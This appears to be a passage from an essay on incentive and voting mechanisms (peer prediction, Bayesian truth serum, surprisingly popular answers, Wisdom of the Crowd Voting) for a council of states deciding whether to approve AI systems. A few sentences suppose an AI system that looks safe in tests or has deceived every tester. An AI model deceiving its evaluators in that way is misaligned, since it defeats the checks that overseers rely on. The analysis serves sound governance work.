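| One state reports the opposite of its finding, the others are honest | 73.1% for that state |
| All nine always report a favourable finding | 82.4% |

Honesty is an equilibrium because a state earns less if it is the only one to lie. But all nine states can earn more by ignoring their evidence and agreeing to say yes, and that is also an equilibrium.

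People find such arrangements quickly. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which online workers repeatedly played a simple version of the game. They soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid better, and were less truthful than workers on a fixed wage. The test heavily favoured the fixed wage, because telling the truth took no effort. But states would also deal with each other repeatedly, and they could make such arrangements through their embassies.

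Later versions compare answers across many questions and give no credit for agreeing on everything, which can make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. A council could use the separate items of a safety test as the questions. Lehmann still concludes that no such method fully resists collusion.

Correlated evidence strengthens the incentive to be honest. If the states' findings were unrelated, a state's finding wouldn't help it predict anyone else's, and lying wouldn't reduce its expected reward. In the earlier example of a shared test that decides every vote half the time, two states' findings agree 79% of the time instead of 58%. If the council adjusts its predictions to match, lying reduces a state's expected reward by 34% of the maximum instead of 2.6%. The same shared test lowers the accuracy of a majority from 90% to 80%, because the states' mistakes are less likely to cancel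 out. Peer prediction only requires that one state's finding help predict another's, so it rewards honest reports of what a test showed, even if the test was wrong.

In 1988, the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean used correlation in a similar way to get auction bidders to reveal what an item was worth to them. If the bidders' private valuations are suitably correlated, the seller can require each bidder to accept a bet on what the others report. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet, while a dishonest one loses more than the lie could gain. Such bets could get even states with a stake in the decision to report honestly, and they needn't cost the council anything on average. But the bets must be enormous when the correlation is weak. With the nine states' independent evidence, deterring a lie worth $20 billion would take a maximum reward of about $780 billion and similarly large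 entry fees.

Most of this literature avoids the problem by assuming that people care only about their payment. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes this assumption, and Lehmann adds that advisers who care about the final decision need different mechanisms. States voting on AI do care about the decision, so the assumption is plainly false for them.

Rewarding accuracy suits hired experts better, and a simple method called reciprocal scoring has done well in an experiment. Forecasters earn more the closer their group's median estimate is to another group's. Karger and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this with 1,284 people, some of whom had to predict superforecasters' forecasts. According to Lehmann, these participants were significantly more accurate than people with no incentive, and about as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes. They may have treated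 the superforecasters as a good substitute for the truth, so two ordinary expert teams might do less well. An expert with rare evidence may also leave it out if the other team is unlikely to have it.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and if their predictions are accurate. Someone who expects to be in the minority can therefore still score best by answering truthfully.

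The original version needs a large group, although others have since adapted it for as few as three people who answer yes or no. The method is also so hard to explain that experimenters usually just tell participants that honesty will be rewarded. That assurance changes how people answer. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Governments would presumably want to see the formula before relying on such an assurance.

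*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to set a payment. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Yes therefore gets a smaller share of the vote than people predicted on average, and the method correctly selects no.

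Across 490 questions on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Later results are mixed, and Lehmann cites several studies in which the method did little or no better than simpler ones.

Choosing the surprisingly popular answer could help a council if AI systems tend to look safe in tests. Suppose each of nine states gets a favourable finding 90% of the time if alignment is adequate and 60% of the time if it isn't. The states know these rates and start from even odds that alignment is adequate. A simple majority would approve 73% of inadequate systems. States with favourable findings should predict that 78% of findings will be favourable, and the others should predict 66%. If six of the nine findings are favourable, that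 share (67%) is below the average prediction of 74%, so the surprisingly popular answer is no. With seven, it is yes. The method approves 23% of inadequate systems and 95% of adequate ones, and the council doesn't need to know how misleading the tests are.

That is a big improvement but still far too lax for a standard of 0.99, because in this example even nine favourable findings make adequacy only 97.5% likely.

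The method is also easy to manipulate. When six findings are favourable, a single state that wants approval can predict that none will be, which lowers the average prediction to 65% and changes the result to yes. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments from the truth serum, but these would again have to be huge to outweigh a national stake. If a system has deceived every tester, nobody knows to expect a misleading majority. The states will then accurately predict each other's mistaken reports, so they can get excellent peer-based scores even when their answer is wrong.

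### A vote that needs no payments

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, try to get honest answers from voters who care about the decision, without paying them. Adapted to a council, their questionnaire would ask each state which of four statements describes it:

- It wants approval whatever the others have found.
- It wants refusal whatever the others have found.
- Its evidence has made it more favourable to approval than before.
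- Its evidence has made it less favourable to approval than before.

States that choose either of the last two also predict what share of members will choose the first or third. If most states are committed to one side, that side wins. Otherwise, the council approves if the share of favourable answers exceeds the median prediction. A committed supporter counts as a favourable answer with a prediction of zero, and a committed opponent as an unfavourable answer with a prediction of 100%. Committed states can't gain by lying, because their answers are already counted in the way that most helps their side. Using the median also limits the damage from extreme predictions. In the example above, the median would stay at 78% after the false prediction, and the answer would still be no.

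In a large enough group, honest answers almost always produce the decision that an informed majority would want, and no group of voters can gain more than a negligible amount by lying together. But the guarantee is weak for small groups. When evidence is right 70% of the time, the formula guarantees a 99% chance of the right result only if more than 1,600 voters are open to persuasion. The number actually needed is probably much lower, but the formula gives no guarantee for a group of nine.

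Everyone must also know how many voters are committed to each side. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no mechanism with these properties can work without this information, which governments would try to conceal. In their model, voters may be stubborn, but good news about the system never makes any of them more opposed to it. But if some states hope for a failure, the impossibility result of Deng and colleagues applies, and no mechanism of this sort will work when the two camps are close in size.

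### Leaving the tests to others

Even honest states may not bother to gather evidence. Suppose each of the nine states loses 100 units if the council decides wrongly, a test uses up 5 units, and the council follows the majority of the findings it receives. If five states test, the council is right 84% of the time, and each tester would lose more than 5 units by stopping. But a sixth test could only turn a narrow majority into a tie, so none of the other four states has a reason to run one. If all nine tested, the council would be right 90% of the time. The four extra tests would use 20 units and reduce the states' combined losses by about 58.

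If just one state has tested, a second yes-or-no finding adds nothing, so the others might all leave the work to that state even if testing were free. Koriyama and Szentes (2009) describe this case in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, but argue that free-riding generally does little harm. In their model, a committee has a best size, and any larger committee still does better than one two members below that size. This result requires the value of each extra finding to fall quickly enough, which isn't true of yes-or-no findings but can be true of evidence that varies in strength. States that share detailed results therefore have more reason to investigate than states that only report a verdict.

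A unanimity rule gives states little reason to test when tests are poor, because a single vote then rarely decides the outcome. If the other eight states vote on their evidence and competence is 0.7, a state's vote is pivotal 2.9% of the time under unanimity, compared with 13.6% under a simple majority. At a competence of 0.9, the unanimity figure rises to 21.5%. Koriyama and Szentes report Nicola Persico's 2004 result that a rule demanding strong consensus is best only if the evidence is accurate enough.

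Scoring rules handle this problem better than they handle national advantage, because the reward only has to cover the cost of a test. Suppose a $10 million test lets a state forecast a checkable event with 70% confidence instead of 50%. The council could set the maximum quadratic reward at $250 million and subtract what a 50% forecast would earn. A state that tested would then receive $40 million when right and pay $60 million when wrong, for an average gain of $10 million, which equals the cost of the test.

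Rewards that depend on other people's answers can also encourage effort. In an experiment by Baillon and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, people could do extra unpaid tasks to get more evidence. They did so more often when they could bet on other participants' answers than when they had no incentive, but less often than when they bet on the truth. A council may find it simpler to reimburse each test and inspect the logs. That ensures the test takes place, but not that anyone thinks hard about the results.

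### Informing the vote or replacing it

A council of nine could weight states' findings by how well each state had forecast the results of held-back tests. Reciprocal scoring could help an expert panel estimate the risk, and states would see that estimate before they vote. The council could also check whether the surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's. If it does, the council should ask the minority what they know before it decides.

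A decision market could replace the vote on the facts, but only if the council were willing to approve some systems at random. Schoenebeck and Tao's mechanism could replace the policy vote in a body with hundreds of members whose loyalties were well known. No council in the draft agreements fits either description. Peer prediction and the truth serum produce payments, not decisions, so they could support a vote but not replace it. Lehmann doesn't yet recommend any policy use of methods that lack a verified outcome, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak.
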